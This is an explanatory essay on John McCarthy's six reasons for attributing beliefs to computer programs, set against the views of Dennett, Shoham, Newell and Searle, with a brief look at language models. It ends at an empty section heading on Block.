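# Six reasons for attributing beliefs to computer programs

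## McCarthy's question and his six reasons

People often describe computers in the words they use for one another. A customer might say the cash machine thinks her account is empty, or a programmer might say the operating system believes a job has already run. Such statements are ascriptions (some writers say attributions) because they credit a system with a belief, a goal or some other mental quality.

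In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) asked what people gain by attributing beliefs to a program when they could read the program instead. McCarthy was a computer scientist at Stanford University and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. His interest in the question was partly practical, because he wanted programs that could get information and help from people and other programs. A program that plans trips, for example, has to work out what a travel agent knows. He gave six reasons for attributing beliefs to programs, none of which depends on whether programs are conscious.

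### The puzzle

McCarthy posed the question for a case where talk of beliefs seems least necessary, in which we have a program's complete listing, the full text of its instructions. The listing stays the same while the program runs, but the program's state, meaning everything in its memory at a given moment, changes. Anyone who has the listing, the starting state and the inputs can in principle work out everything the program will do by simulation, which means executing its steps one after another, together with the steps of whatever surroundings it interacts with.

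Suppose a cash machine's program refuses any request for more than the recorded balance. A customer's recorded balance is 40 dollars. She deposited 100 dollars at a counter that morning, but the machine won't receive the counter's records until that night. When she asks for 60 dollars, a simulation of the program compares 60 with 40 and predicts a refusal. The customer says the machine thinks she has too little money because it doesn't yet know about the deposit. Her explanation fits the outcome the simulation predicted, but the simulation made no use of the ideas of thinking or knowing.

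Before listing his reasons, McCarthy gave a general answer, that we ascribe mental qualities to a machine for the same reason we ascribe any others, to express the information we have about it. Information requires a range of possibilities, so an ascription has to distinguish the machine's present state from its past or future states, from the state it would have in other conditions, or from the states of other machines. Talk of beliefs is useful if it helps to draw those distinctions. McCarthy described his question as the converse of reductionism, because he asked how to ascribe mental qualities to a physical system rather than how to reduce mental qualities to physical ones.

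### The six reasons

The cash machine example comes from McCarthy's popular essay on the same subject, *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983). With some added details, the example can illustrate every item on the 1979 list.

1. Having a program's text does not give anyone the contents of its memory at this moment. The state is "usually not directly observable", and beliefs and goals may be the readiest way to express what we can find out about it. The customer has never seen the machine's records, yet "it doesn't know about my deposit" tells a listener something true about them.

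2. Simulation may be out of reach. It may run "a billion times too slow", or we may lack the starting conditions of the environment or the laws by which it changes. A prediction from beliefs may need no computer at all: the customer expects another refusal this afternoon and comes back tomorrow.

3. Beliefs may allow us to derive general statements about the program's behaviour that we could not get from "any finite number of simulations". "The machine never pays out money that it believes is not in the account" covers every customer on every day, whereas a thousand simulated withdrawals cover a thousand withdrawals.

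4. A structure of beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the details in the listing. A new bank clerk learns in a minute that the machine takes whoever enters the right secret number to be the owner of the account, and may never read a line of code.

5. Beliefs help with repairs. They probably lie close to what the designer had in mind, so a person can often start by "diagnosing what is wrong as a false belief" and then open up the program only far enough to find how it represents that belief and what caused it. If the machine charges a late fee to a customer who paid on time, the technician asks why it believes the payment was late and goes to the part that records dates.

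6. Beliefs may be the best way to state how a program differs from another one, actual or hypothetical. One bank's machine believes that a cheque is money as soon as the customer deposits it; another bank's machine believes this only once the cheque has cleared.

McCarthy called all six reasons "epistemological", meaning that they concern what we can know and what we can do with that knowledge. Ascribing beliefs is a way "to adapt to limitations on our ability to acquire knowledge", and on our ability to predict and generalise from it. In a note he linked this to a distinction he had drawn earlier with Patrick Hayes. A description is metaphysically adequate if it can represent the complete facts, whether or not anyone can learn them. Laplace thought that the positions and velocities of all the particles gave such a description of the universe. A description is epistemologically adequate if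 it can express the information that somebody actually has in given circumstances. The positions and velocities of molecules are a poor way to describe a cup of hot coffee by that standard, because nobody looking at the cup knows them.

A program's listing and the full contents of its memory together give a metaphysically adequate description of it. McCarthy claims that people also need an epistemologically adequate description, which for machines, especially future intelligent ones, has to include mental concepts. The value of ascribing beliefs therefore depends on who is ascribing them. Someone who could read all of a program's memory at any moment and simulate it at any speed would have much less use for belief talk. They would still have some use for it in making general statements, because they could run only finitely many simulations, however fast.

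He also compared the step from code to beliefs with steps that engineers take every day. Electric fields give a transistor its properties as a circuit element, transistors make up logic gates, and gates make up a computer that obeys a set of instructions. Someone programming in a higher-level language doesn't need to know about any of this. But he pointed out a difference. The values at the program's level completely determine its behaviour at that level, so someone working out its result can ignore the circuits. When we ascribe mental structure to human beings, we get "highly incomplete systems", which leave some behaviour open even where the underlying machinery is deterministic. The same is presumably true when we ascribe beliefs to programs, since we can know that the cash machine thinks the account is empty without knowing which words it will put on the screen.

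### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

At the start of the paper, McCarthy distinguished between whether it is legitimate to say that a program believes something and whether it is useful. Saying so is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand how the machine is built, what it has done or will do, or how to repair or improve it.

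A listener can infer the same things from "the machine doesn't know about the deposit" as from "the clerk doesn't know about the deposit": news of the deposit has not arrived, a refusal is likely, and the refusals should stop once the news arrives. If the two sentences carry the same information, the ascription to the machine is legitimate. Whether it is also useful depends on what else the listener knows and wants to do.

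In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy had no patience with the person who says that a terminal hates him and then bashes it. But he defended the manufacturer of an electric blanket, whose instructions warned buyers that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and would make the bed too cold. He wrote that the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. Most people can understand a thermostatic control without the word "think", but it probably helped some buyers.

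McCarthy wrote in the 1979 paper that ascribing beliefs is perhaps never logically required, even for humans, but that we may need to do it to say reasonably briefly what we know about a machine's state in a particular situation. A machine's complexity does not determine whether ascribing beliefs to it is appropriate. McCarthy observed that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, even though cars are more complex than thermostats.

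McCarthy thought ascription most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats and operating systems, and most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely. When we have a program's complete listing, we can best check an ascription but also seem to need it least. The six reasons are meant to show that some need remains, because someone with the listing may still not know the program's state, be short of time, or be unable to follow the code. In the 1983 essay, he located the benefit of ascription in cases where no one, or only an expert, understands the machine physically.

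The philosopher Daniel Dennett had published similar views in 1971. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. McCarthy acknowledged the similarity but said his own emphasis was on criteria for ascribing a particular mental quality to a particular machine.

### The thermostat and the belief predicate

McCarthy stated such criteria using a belief predicate, B(s, p), which is true when a machine in state s counts as believing the sentence p. The sentences belong to the language of whoever describes the machine. McCarthy had made this point in an earlier note, *Are Beliefs an Epi-Phenomenon?* (1972), remarking that we can say a dog believes its master is holding the ball behind his back without implying that the dog uses any language.

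His simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the temperature is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the temperature is a degree below, and leaves the heat as it is in between. The simplest belief predicate for this device involves only three sentences:

| State s of the thermostat | B(s, "The room is too cold") | B(s, "The room is OK") | B(s, "The room is too hot") | Message to the furnace |
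|---|---|---|---|---|
| A degree or more below the setting | true | false | false | turn on |
| Within a degree of the setting | false | true | false | none |
| A degree or more above the setting | false | false | true | turn off |

McCarthy added one goal, that the room should be OK. The last column then follows from the others by the principle of rationality that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. The thermostat has no other beliefs. It has no opinion on the weather or on who won the battle of Waterloo, and it does not believe that it believes the room is too hot. It does not even have a belief about whether the heat is on. In the middle row, the furnace may be on or off, depending on whether the temperature has been rising or falling, and the thermostat believes "The room is OK" in both cases. The belief predicate therefore omits the furnace's state, which a full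 description of the heating system would include.

McCarthy mentioned a slightly more complex alternative to this table, a predicate with one belief about what the temperature should be and another about what it is. He could not say which was better in general, though he would choose beliefs about the actual temperature if he wanted to consider errors in the thermometer. He therefore needed some way to judge candidate predicates, and he thought it impossible to write a single formula that would pick out the beliefs of every machine in every world.

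What he offered was a set of conditions that a good B should meet. He called this a second-order definition, because it describes the predicate B itself, where B describes states of the machine. The conditions are deliberately loose:

- The beliefs should include the sufficiently obvious consequences of some of the others.
- They should change in a reasonable way and not too fast, as a result of older beliefs, observations or messages.
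- They should be as consistent as possible.
- Together with the goals, they should account for as much of the machine's behaviour as possible.
- If the machine makes assertions, these should be among its beliefs, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.
- Sometimes we shall want to include beliefs about the machine's own beliefs or ignorance.
- Of two predicates that explain equally much, we should prefer the one that ascribes fewer beliefs. This is why a stone, which neither changes nor behaves, gets none.

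The thermostat easily meets the conditions. Its beliefs come from observation and lead to action that fits the goal, and they cannot conflict because it holds only one at a time. It does no reasoning, so the condition about consequences does not apply.

If several reasonably good predicates exist, McCarthy counts the machine as believing p only if it believes p under all of them. This rule gives a sensible result for the thermostat. A predicate under which the thermostat believes "it should be 20 degrees" and "it is 18 degrees" should also include the obvious consequence that the room is too cold. The belief that the room is too cold is therefore present in both descriptions of the thermostat, while the belief that it is 18 degrees is present in only one. McCarthy did not expect good predicates to conflict seriously for systems of practical interest. He compared this to solving a cryptogram,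 where nobody proves that a solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short.

Most of the six reasons barely apply to a thermostat, and McCarthy admitted that ascribing beliefs to one is "of modest intellectual benefit". Anyone can learn its state by reading the thermometer and the setting, simulating it takes a moment, and the whole listing fits in a sentence. The ascription is somewhat more useful when we consider the class of all possible thermostats. McCarthy also used the example because its simplicity makes clear what an ascription involves, and partly to provoke people who regarded the belief talk as "mere intellectual sloppiness". *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* states more bluntly that if we only had thermostats to think about, we would not bother with the concept of belief, just as we would not bother with the concept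 of number if we only ever thought about zero and one.

### How the list grew

McCarthy developed the argument over several years. In the 1972 note he compared describing minds in terms of stimulus and response with describing them in terms of beliefs, and treated the choice as an empirical matter. His main argument, which resembles his later reasons, was that many important facts are more stable than our ways of learning about them, and that a robot's designer can be surer that the machine must represent such a fact than of exactly how it should do so. In *Notes for paper on use of mental terms by programs* (1974) he considered a program that believes a tape is rewound without believing that it believes this.

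McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* presents the puzzle of the complete listing in a partial draft dated 29 April 1976, with five reasons listed under it. The drafts of 29 May and 3 December 1976 contain the same five. The fifth is the repair of faults, and all three drafts attach a caution to it. McCarthy wrote that explaining a thing by its purpose works if somebody designed it or natural selection shaped it, but fails for the rest of nature.

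The comparison of programs appears as the sixth reason in the memo of March 1979 and again in the draft of 30 April 1979, so McCarthy added it between December 1976 and March 1979. In the same period he added the paragraph about telling a machine's state apart from its other states and from the states of other machines. The two additions fit together, because comparing programs is an obvious use for an ascription that is supposed to distinguish one machine from another. Martin Ringle included the paper in the collection *Philosophical Perspectives in Artificial Intelligence* later in 1979.

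McCarthy later went further in *Ascriptionism*, notes from December 1983, where he proposed regarding belief as an ascription rather than an intrinsic property of the believer. The six reasons do not depend on this doctrine. A reader who thinks a real belief must be a definite inner state can still accept that talking as if a program had beliefs saves time or helps people find faults.

The reasons also make different kinds of claims. Two of them, describing a hidden state and predicting without simulation, concern particular facts about the program's current state and what it will do next. A third, deriving general statements, concerns everything the program could ever do. The other three, understanding a program, repairing it and comparing it with another, concern the work of people who build programs.

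## The case that usefulness justifies the ascription

People who defend belief ascriptions by their usefulness disagree about what that usefulness shows. Suppose the customer says that the cash machine doesn't know about her deposit, and on that basis correctly predicts that it will refuse her again this afternoon. Her success may justify only her continuing to speak that way. It may be evidence that the machine really has the beliefs she ascribes to it, much as a fever is evidence of an infection. Or being predictable in this way may be all there is to having beliefs, in which case consistent success is enough to show that the machine has them. McCarthy made only the first of these claims. Dennett claimed much the same in 1971, but made a much stronger claim ten years later.

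### Belief as a term in an approximate theory

The concept of belief tends to become vague under close examination. Nobody can say exactly which states of a computer's memory would count as believing that an account is nearly empty, so a critic may conclude that attributing this belief to the computer has no real meaning. McCarthy replied that some concepts have a definite meaning only within a theory, which may cover only some aspects of the world. His term for this was definition relative to an approximate theory.

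His sketch starts with a detailed theory T, which describes the world by a state s, and an approximate theory T′, which uses its own state s′. T′ applies only under some conditions. When they hold, some s′ corresponds to s, and certain quantities agree across the two theories, so that f(s) = f′(s′). But T′ may also contain quantities that match nothing in T. We can sometimes construct counterparts in T for these quantities, but they will often look arbitrary, because people have only used the quantities within T′.

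The cases McCarthy knew of all involved counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose a theory contains three quantities, x, y and z, and a law u = f(x, y, z), where f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. If x, y and z are all 1, then "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true in the theory, because there we can change x without changing y or z. Outside the theory, the world isn't usually divided into parts that we can change one at a time, so someone might object that if x had been 2, y would have been 3 and u might not have been 5.

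McCarthy gave the example of two ski instructors arguing over a pupil's fall. One thinks the pupil would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and the other blames him for not putting his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the turn and agree that the first instructor was right. McCarthy explains that they share a theory of skiing in which the question has an answer, so neither has to imagine an entire world as much like ours as possible except for the pupil's stance.

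Statements about beliefs work in the same way. "The machine refused because it believed the account held too little" implies that it would have paid if it had believed otherwise and everything else had been the same. But no single memory state corresponds to changing only that belief, since an engineer could raise the recorded balance, add a deposit to the log, or do both. In a theory that describes the machine by its beliefs and goals, changing one belief is well defined, and the statement is plainly true.

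This allowed McCarthy to divide the argument in two. What the machine believes, given the theory, is an internal question, which is likely to be technical and to have an answer people can agree on. Whether to adopt the theory at all is an external question, on which people may continue to disagree for philosophical reasons. Usefulness bears on the external question because it gives us a reason to adopt the theory as a whole, and the theory then determines which beliefs we ascribe.

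### Judging a whole set of beliefs

Such a theory needs a belief predicate, and McCarthy's second-order definition is a standard for choosing one. He wrote it as β(W, M, B), meaning that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. "Good" means that the beliefs match our ideas of what M would believe, even if they are false. The definition applies to whole sets of beliefs, so nobody has to defend a single ascription, such as "it thinks the account is nearly empty", by itself.

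The cash machine shows how the seven conditions work together. If the machine believes that the balance is 40 dollars and the request is for 60, it should believe the obvious consequence that the request is too large. Its belief about the balance should change when it pays out money or receives the counter's records, but not whenever somebody touches a key. It should not believe that the same account holds both 40 and 140 dollars. Its beliefs, together with a goal of never paying out more than the account holds, should make it rational to refuse the request. If it prints "insufficient funds", it should believe that the funds are insufficient, unless we want to ascribe to it a goal of deceiving customers. An ordinary machine needs no beliefs about its own beliefs, but one that requested fresh records from the bank whenever its copy was old might reasonably count as believing that it did not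 know the balance.

The last condition, economy, excludes beliefs that don't help explain what the machine does. Someone could add that the machine considers the customer careless with money, but nothing it does would depend on this belief. Under McCarthy's rule, if ascription B1 includes only some of the beliefs in ascription B2 but accounts for all the changes of state and outputs that B2 accounts for, we should prefer B1.

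Under the same rule, stones have no beliefs, because an empty predicate, under which the stone believes nothing, explains everything it does. The empty predicate fails for the cash machine because it doesn't explain the machine's refusals and payments.

However, the economy rule only compares one set of beliefs with another. It doesn't compare ascribing beliefs with a plain mechanical description, which is sometimes better.

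### Shoham's light switch

Shoham (1993) presented agent-oriented programming, a framework in which the programmer specifies a program's state as a set of beliefs, decisions, capabilities and obligations. He therefore had good reason to favour ascription, but he pointed out that we can also coherently treat a light switch as an extremely cooperative agent. On this view, the switch can transmit current whenever it likes, and it does so exactly when it believes that we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it.

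The description always gives the right prediction. It also fits McCarthy's conditions well. The switch's belief about our wishes changes only when the switch gets a message, never conflicts with another belief, and leads to action that suits the switch's goal. Shoham objected that we gain nothing from the description, because we already understand the switch well enough to describe it more simply. An ascription can therefore be coherent and accurate but still pointless. This is no problem for someone who claims only that we may ascribe beliefs, not that we have to. It is a harder case for anyone who thinks that successful prediction makes something a believer.

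### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, that an opponent could use to predict a chess-playing computer's next move.

An opponent using the physical stance would start with the machine's physical condition and the laws of nature, then trace the energy put in at the keyboard through the circuits until the machine printed a reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but called it a "pointless and herculean labor". People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when they notice that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

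From the design stance, the opponent would ignore the physics and assume that every part works as intended. Like McCarthy's reader with the complete listing, he could work out the machine's move by following the program's instructions. His prediction would fail only if the machine malfunctioned. According to Dennett, the best chess computers of the day had already become too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance.

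The opponent's best hope was therefore to assume that the machine would play well. He took the intentional stance, asking what the most rational move would be, given the computer's goals, the rules of chess, and the information the computer had, including any misinformation. He assumed that the machine worked as designed and that the design was good. His prediction would fail if either assumption was wrong, or if the position had no single best move. Dennett admitted that such predictions were "very precarious", but they came true often enough to make the method worthwhile.

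In 1971 he claimed no more than that for the method. He wrote that doubts about whether the computer really had beliefs were misplaced, because his definition of an intentional system did not imply that it had them. We could call what we ascribe to it beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots" and still make the same predictions. Choosing a stance was a practical decision, and one person could use all three, treating the computer as a rational agent when playing against it, as a designed system when improving it, and as a physical object when repairing it.

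Dennett also thought that the intentional stance leaves intelligence unexplained, because anyone who explains behaviour by rational belief has already assumed it. He compared this to taking out a loan, which the theorist has to repay by finding a design that produces the behaviour without an intelligent reader or commander hidden inside. McCarthy (1990), in notes on Dennett's later book *The Intentional Stance*, similarly wanted people in artificial intelligence to take the design stance more seriously, and suggested a formal language for Dennett's puzzles about belief.

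### From a useful strategy to real belief

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the much stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On his view, a system has a particular belief when that belief appears in the best, most predictive interpretation of the system, and there is nothing more to having it. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism.

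Dennett himself raised an obvious objection. We could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict, correctly, that it will stay put. If a correct prediction like this is enough to justify ascribing beliefs, then everything has beliefs.

His answer was that the strategy does not help us predict the lectern. We already knew it would do nothing, and we made up beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, the strategy is often the only practical way to predict what they will do. But this answer appears to make belief depend on the observer. An engineer can predict a simple device without attributing beliefs to it, and a more powerful mind might be able to do the same with us.

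The philosopher Robert Nozick put this objection as a story about Martians who are such good physicists that they can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing figures days in advance, without ever thinking of anyone as wanting or believing anything. Does it follow that, from their point of view, we are not believers?

Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. They can predict every finger movement and vocal cord vibration as a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But any number of other movements, by any number of other people, would have placed the same order and had almost the same effect on the market. Unless the Martians see this, they have missed a real pattern. Dennett compared them to someone who has studied one spark plug in detail but doesn't realise that various other devices would fit the same socket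 and run the engine equally well.

Dennett extended the story to a contest in which a Martian and a human listen to Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, then predict what will happen next. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a vast number of interactions, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. To him the human's performance looks like magic. A member of Dennett's Oxford audience objected that the Martian could include the human in his calculations, and would then not be surprised by the human's prediction. Dennett accepted this, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that the human, to him a piece of mechanism,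 had produced a true prediction from so little information.

The Martian could also calculate what would happen if the stockbroker moved differently. After enough calculations, he would have a long list of movements with the same effect. To say briefly what they had in common, he would need some equivalent of "ways of ordering 500 shares". This is good reason to think that the pattern exists whether or not an observer needs it. It is less clear that finding the pattern is the same as finding a belief. That conclusion depends on Dennett's claim that a belief is nothing more than such a pattern.

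Dennett accepted that we are free to choose whether to use the intentional stance, but held that its success or failure would be an objective fact about the system. On this view, the customer's ascription does not become false when a faster simulator becomes available. But if usefulness only permits her to talk as if the program has beliefs, that permission may lapse, because the simulator's owner has less use for talking that way.

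Dennett was willing to count even a thermostat as a minimal believer, and held that we differ from it only in degree, though the difference is very great. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, a "unity condition", under which intentional concepts are legitimate only when they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. This would exclude thermostats, and presumably Shoham's switch, since one mechanical description covers everything it does, but the stockbroker's orders would easily meet the condition.

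### What makes a pattern real

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a test for whether a pattern is real. The test draws on Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. By this test, a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every item, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

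Dennett's example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. A computer has changed some of the dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no answer per dot. Another way to describe the picture is to state the rule and list the exceptions.

The rule saves less as more dots are wrong. If nine dots are wrong, identifying them takes about 70 bits, so the rule saves a great deal. If a quarter are wrong, identifying them takes about 725 bits, and the rule still saves something. If half are wrong, identifying them alone takes nearly 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing and, by Dennett's test, the bars are no longer a real pattern. A pattern can therefore pass the test and still have many exceptions, and Dennett thought this was true of the pattern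 we describe in terms of beliefs.

He then applied the idea to a computer playing chess in the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which one simple rule determines whether each cell will be on or off at the next moment. Groups of cells can form moving shapes, which could in principle be used to build a general-purpose computer. Dennett quoted an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about ten trillion cells. Nothing in this world is hidden, and anyone who applies the rule can predict the next moment perfectly. This is a very pure form of McCarthy's puzzle, since the observer has the program's complete text and state, and the laws of its environment.

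Even here the observer can save an enormous amount of work. He can stop following cells and treat the grid as a computer with symbols and machine states, or go further and treat it as a chess player trying to checkmate its opponent. He can then work out White's best move in his head instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. His prediction may be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may drift in and break the machine.

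The example shows that belief talk can help even an observer who has all the facts. But saving effort this way is worthwhile only if the predictions mostly come true, and Dennett allowed that the chess program might be far from perfectly rational. The example does not show how well the method would work on a program with muddled goals or poor judgment, which we have to find out case by case.

### When two interpretations both work

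If we decide what a system believes by how well the ascription predicts its behavior, two interpretations that predict equally well pose a problem. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) used the mathematician Claude Shannon's work on codes to argue that this would rarely happen. When the key to a cipher is much shorter than the message, a second sensible solution is extremely improbable. Philosophers imagine a chemistry book that is also a novel in another language, but McCarthy thought this was extremely improbable too. He knew of two short cryptograms with two good solutions each, but concluded that any reasonably elaborate robot would have only one intentional interpretation.

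Dennett had praised the cryptography analogy in *True Believers*, and thought there that radically different interpretations of a person were important in theory but negligible in practice. By 1991 he was more worried about interpretations that mostly agree. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a system for predicting what a woman called Ella will do. Both systems do well over the years, and both men dismiss their mistakes as noise. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can dismiss this mistake as noise too, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett held that there might be no deeper fact about which system had described her real beliefs.

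McCarthy's argument doesn't exclude this, because it concludes only that two wholly different interpretations are very unlikely to both fit a long record of behaviour. His letter allowed that an interpretation might be settled "except for some minor detail", and Dennett argues that the detail may not be minor. McCarthy's rule is to count only the beliefs that appear under every reasonably good predicate, so he would not ascribe the disputed one. But Dennett would say that there are two real patterns, and that an observer may choose between them on practical grounds.

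### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, reached a similar position from the practice of building computers. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) began with the levels at which engineers describe a machine: devices, circuits, logic and programs. Each level has a medium that the system processes, such as voltages, bits or symbols, and laws that determine how the system behaves. Newell proposed another level directly above the program, where the system is an agent with goals and a set of possible actions, and the medium is knowledge. Under this level's one law, the principle of rationality, an agent that knows an action will lead to one of its goals will select that action.

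He defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. In practice, the observer adopts the agent's goals, looks at the surroundings they share, and works out what to do. This requires no model of the agent's internal processing.

Newell held that knowledge is what the symbols and procedures at the program level have the potential to produce, and that nothing in the machine is the knowledge itself. An engineer can point to the voltages in a circuit or the symbols in a memory, but a list of what a good chess player knows about a position would be endless. It would include whether the queen can take the pawn now, next move, if the bishop moves, or after somebody has taken the rook. An observer who doesn't know how the player processes information can't say in advance where the list stops. The symbols and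 procedures can produce these answers as the player needs them.

The description is also "radically incomplete", because an agent's knowledge and goals often don't determine what it will do, whereas a program and its inputs determine what a computer will do. Newell illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A princess knows that a tiger waits behind one door and a beautiful rival behind the other, and she signals to her lover which one to open. Even with a complete account of what she knows, we couldn't tell whether she sent him to the tiger, because no higher principle resolves the conflict between her goals.

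McCarthy asked that a program believe the sufficiently obvious consequences of its beliefs, whereas Newell's agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Newell conceded that this is a poor approximation for someone who has just encountered a new set of mathematical axioms. He thought it a good one for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures.

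Newell nevertheless insisted that the knowledge level exists in the same sense as the other levels, and is "not just a point of view". Any object can be described by its mass, but only some electronic circuits can be described as logic circuits. Likewise, he thought, only some systems behave in ways that the principle of rationality can account for. He called this a scientific hypothesis, which could turn out to be anything from slightly askew to "dead wrong". The usefulness of describing systems by what they know is therefore evidence that the level exists, although Newell didn't look for anything more to knowledge than its function.

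### Language models and the use of success as evidence

Philosophers have recently applied these positions to language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) address the title question as interpretationists, who hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour. In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) start from everyday observations, such as that a chatbot answers questions and makes suggestions. They then argue from plausible connections between mental states: something that answers a question knows things, and something that knows things has beliefs. They describe this argument as evidential, meaning that what the chatbot does is a reason to think it has beliefs, but they don't define belief as doing those things.

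The choice between these views matters when engineers examine how a system works inside. Suppose people predict a system's behaviour very well from its beliefs, but engineers trace everything that happens inside it and find no part that corresponds to any of those beliefs. McCarthy could keep ascribing the beliefs for as long as that remained the easiest way to state what he knew. Dennett would keep ascribing them too, and would still call them real. He thought that behaviour could show a rational order without a matching process inside, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in the bird states them. But anyone who had taken the successful predictions as evidence of beliefs would have to weigh those predictions against the engineers' finding, and might decide that they had worked for some other reason.

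## The case against ascribing beliefs to programs

Some philosophers argue that a machine could behave just like a thinking person and still have no beliefs. If they are right, Dennett was wrong to say that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by ascribing them to it. McCarthy's more modest claim, that we may talk of a program's beliefs when this helps us, could still be true. Other critics reject that claim, arguing that such talk makes people worse at programming, or that so many different sets of beliefs fit the same behaviour that choosing one tells us little.

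### Searle and the thermostat

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing he can't read and a set of English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, which, unknown to him, are questions about a story. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that are good answers, and in time nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. Since he has everything a computer running the program would have, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

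In the same paper, Searle took up McCarthy's statement that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". He agreed that we naturally say an automatic door knows when to open. He argued that our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we describe them in words that properly apply to us. He regarded this as a metaphor that proves nothing about the door. He later compared it to saying that a sentence means that it is raining. The sentence has no mental states, and it has that meaning only because people use it that way.

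Searle thought a science of the mind could not be built on metaphor. It had to say how minds differ from other things, and the difference had to lie in the things themselves. Otherwise, anyone could decide to count hurricanes as minds and people as mindless. He offered no argument against McCarthy's statement, only the assertion that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He asked his readers to think hard for a minute about what the "hunk of metal on the wall" would need in order to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational.

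Searle also told a story about asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed, which is reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). McCarthy listed the three beliefs from his paper, with "just right" instead of "OK".

McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that Searle had misunderstood him. He did not think all machinery has beliefs, and he specifically excluded telephones, light switches and calculators. Ascribing beliefs is useful only for systems "about which someone's knowledge can best be expressed" that way, and the beliefs must also satisfy conditions like those in his 1979 paper. Thermostats are sometimes such systems. We might tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot and turning off the furnace. A child who doesn't know how a thermostat measures temperature still knows what happens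 when somebody is fooled, and can work out that the room will get cold.

Unlike the economy criterion, the word "best" excludes Shoham's cooperative light switch, because anyone who can use a switch can describe it more simply. But the words "someone's knowledge" lend a good deal of support to Searle, because it may then be right to speak of a thermostat's beliefs to a child but not to a heating engineer. Searle would take this as a sign that the beliefs exist only in our way of speaking. McCarthy could accept that, because he had offered ascriptions as a way to express information.

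On anxious and dogmatic beliefs, McCarthy had already said in 1979 that he would ascribe mental qualities one at a time instead of "bundling them in a concept of mind". He refused to answer objections that a machine must do something more before we can credit it with any mental quality. For example, he held that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", because those words belong to our language, not the thermostat's.

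This answer is hard to reconcile with his own test of legitimacy, which is that an ascription should convey the same information about a machine as about a person. If a woman believes the room is too cold, she might put on a coat, ask someone to shut the window, or change her mind when she sees a thermometer. None of this follows for the thermostat, so the listener has to know which of the usual implications to drop. That is easy with a thermostat but much harder with a program that holds conversations.

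McCarthy also answered Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle had added that the man in the room could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would still understand no Chinese. McCarthy called the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll might if he meets the other conditions for understanding. McCarthy also pointed out that a program that understands is no more a theory of understanding than a man who understands is.

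In his paper, Searle considered a robot whose behaviour we could not tell from a human being's. He agreed that we would find it "irresistible" to credit the robot with mental states if we knew nothing more about it. But he argued that we would stop once we could account for its behaviour in another way, especially if we knew that it ran a program. McCarthy's six reasons are for ascribing beliefs even when we have the program's complete listing. Searle is right that the listing removes one motive for doing so, the lack of another explanation. But someone with the listing may still not know the program's present state or have time to simulate it. Searle's argument therefore leaves the six reasons in place, as long as nobody treats them as proof that the program really believes anything.

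### Block's list of conversations

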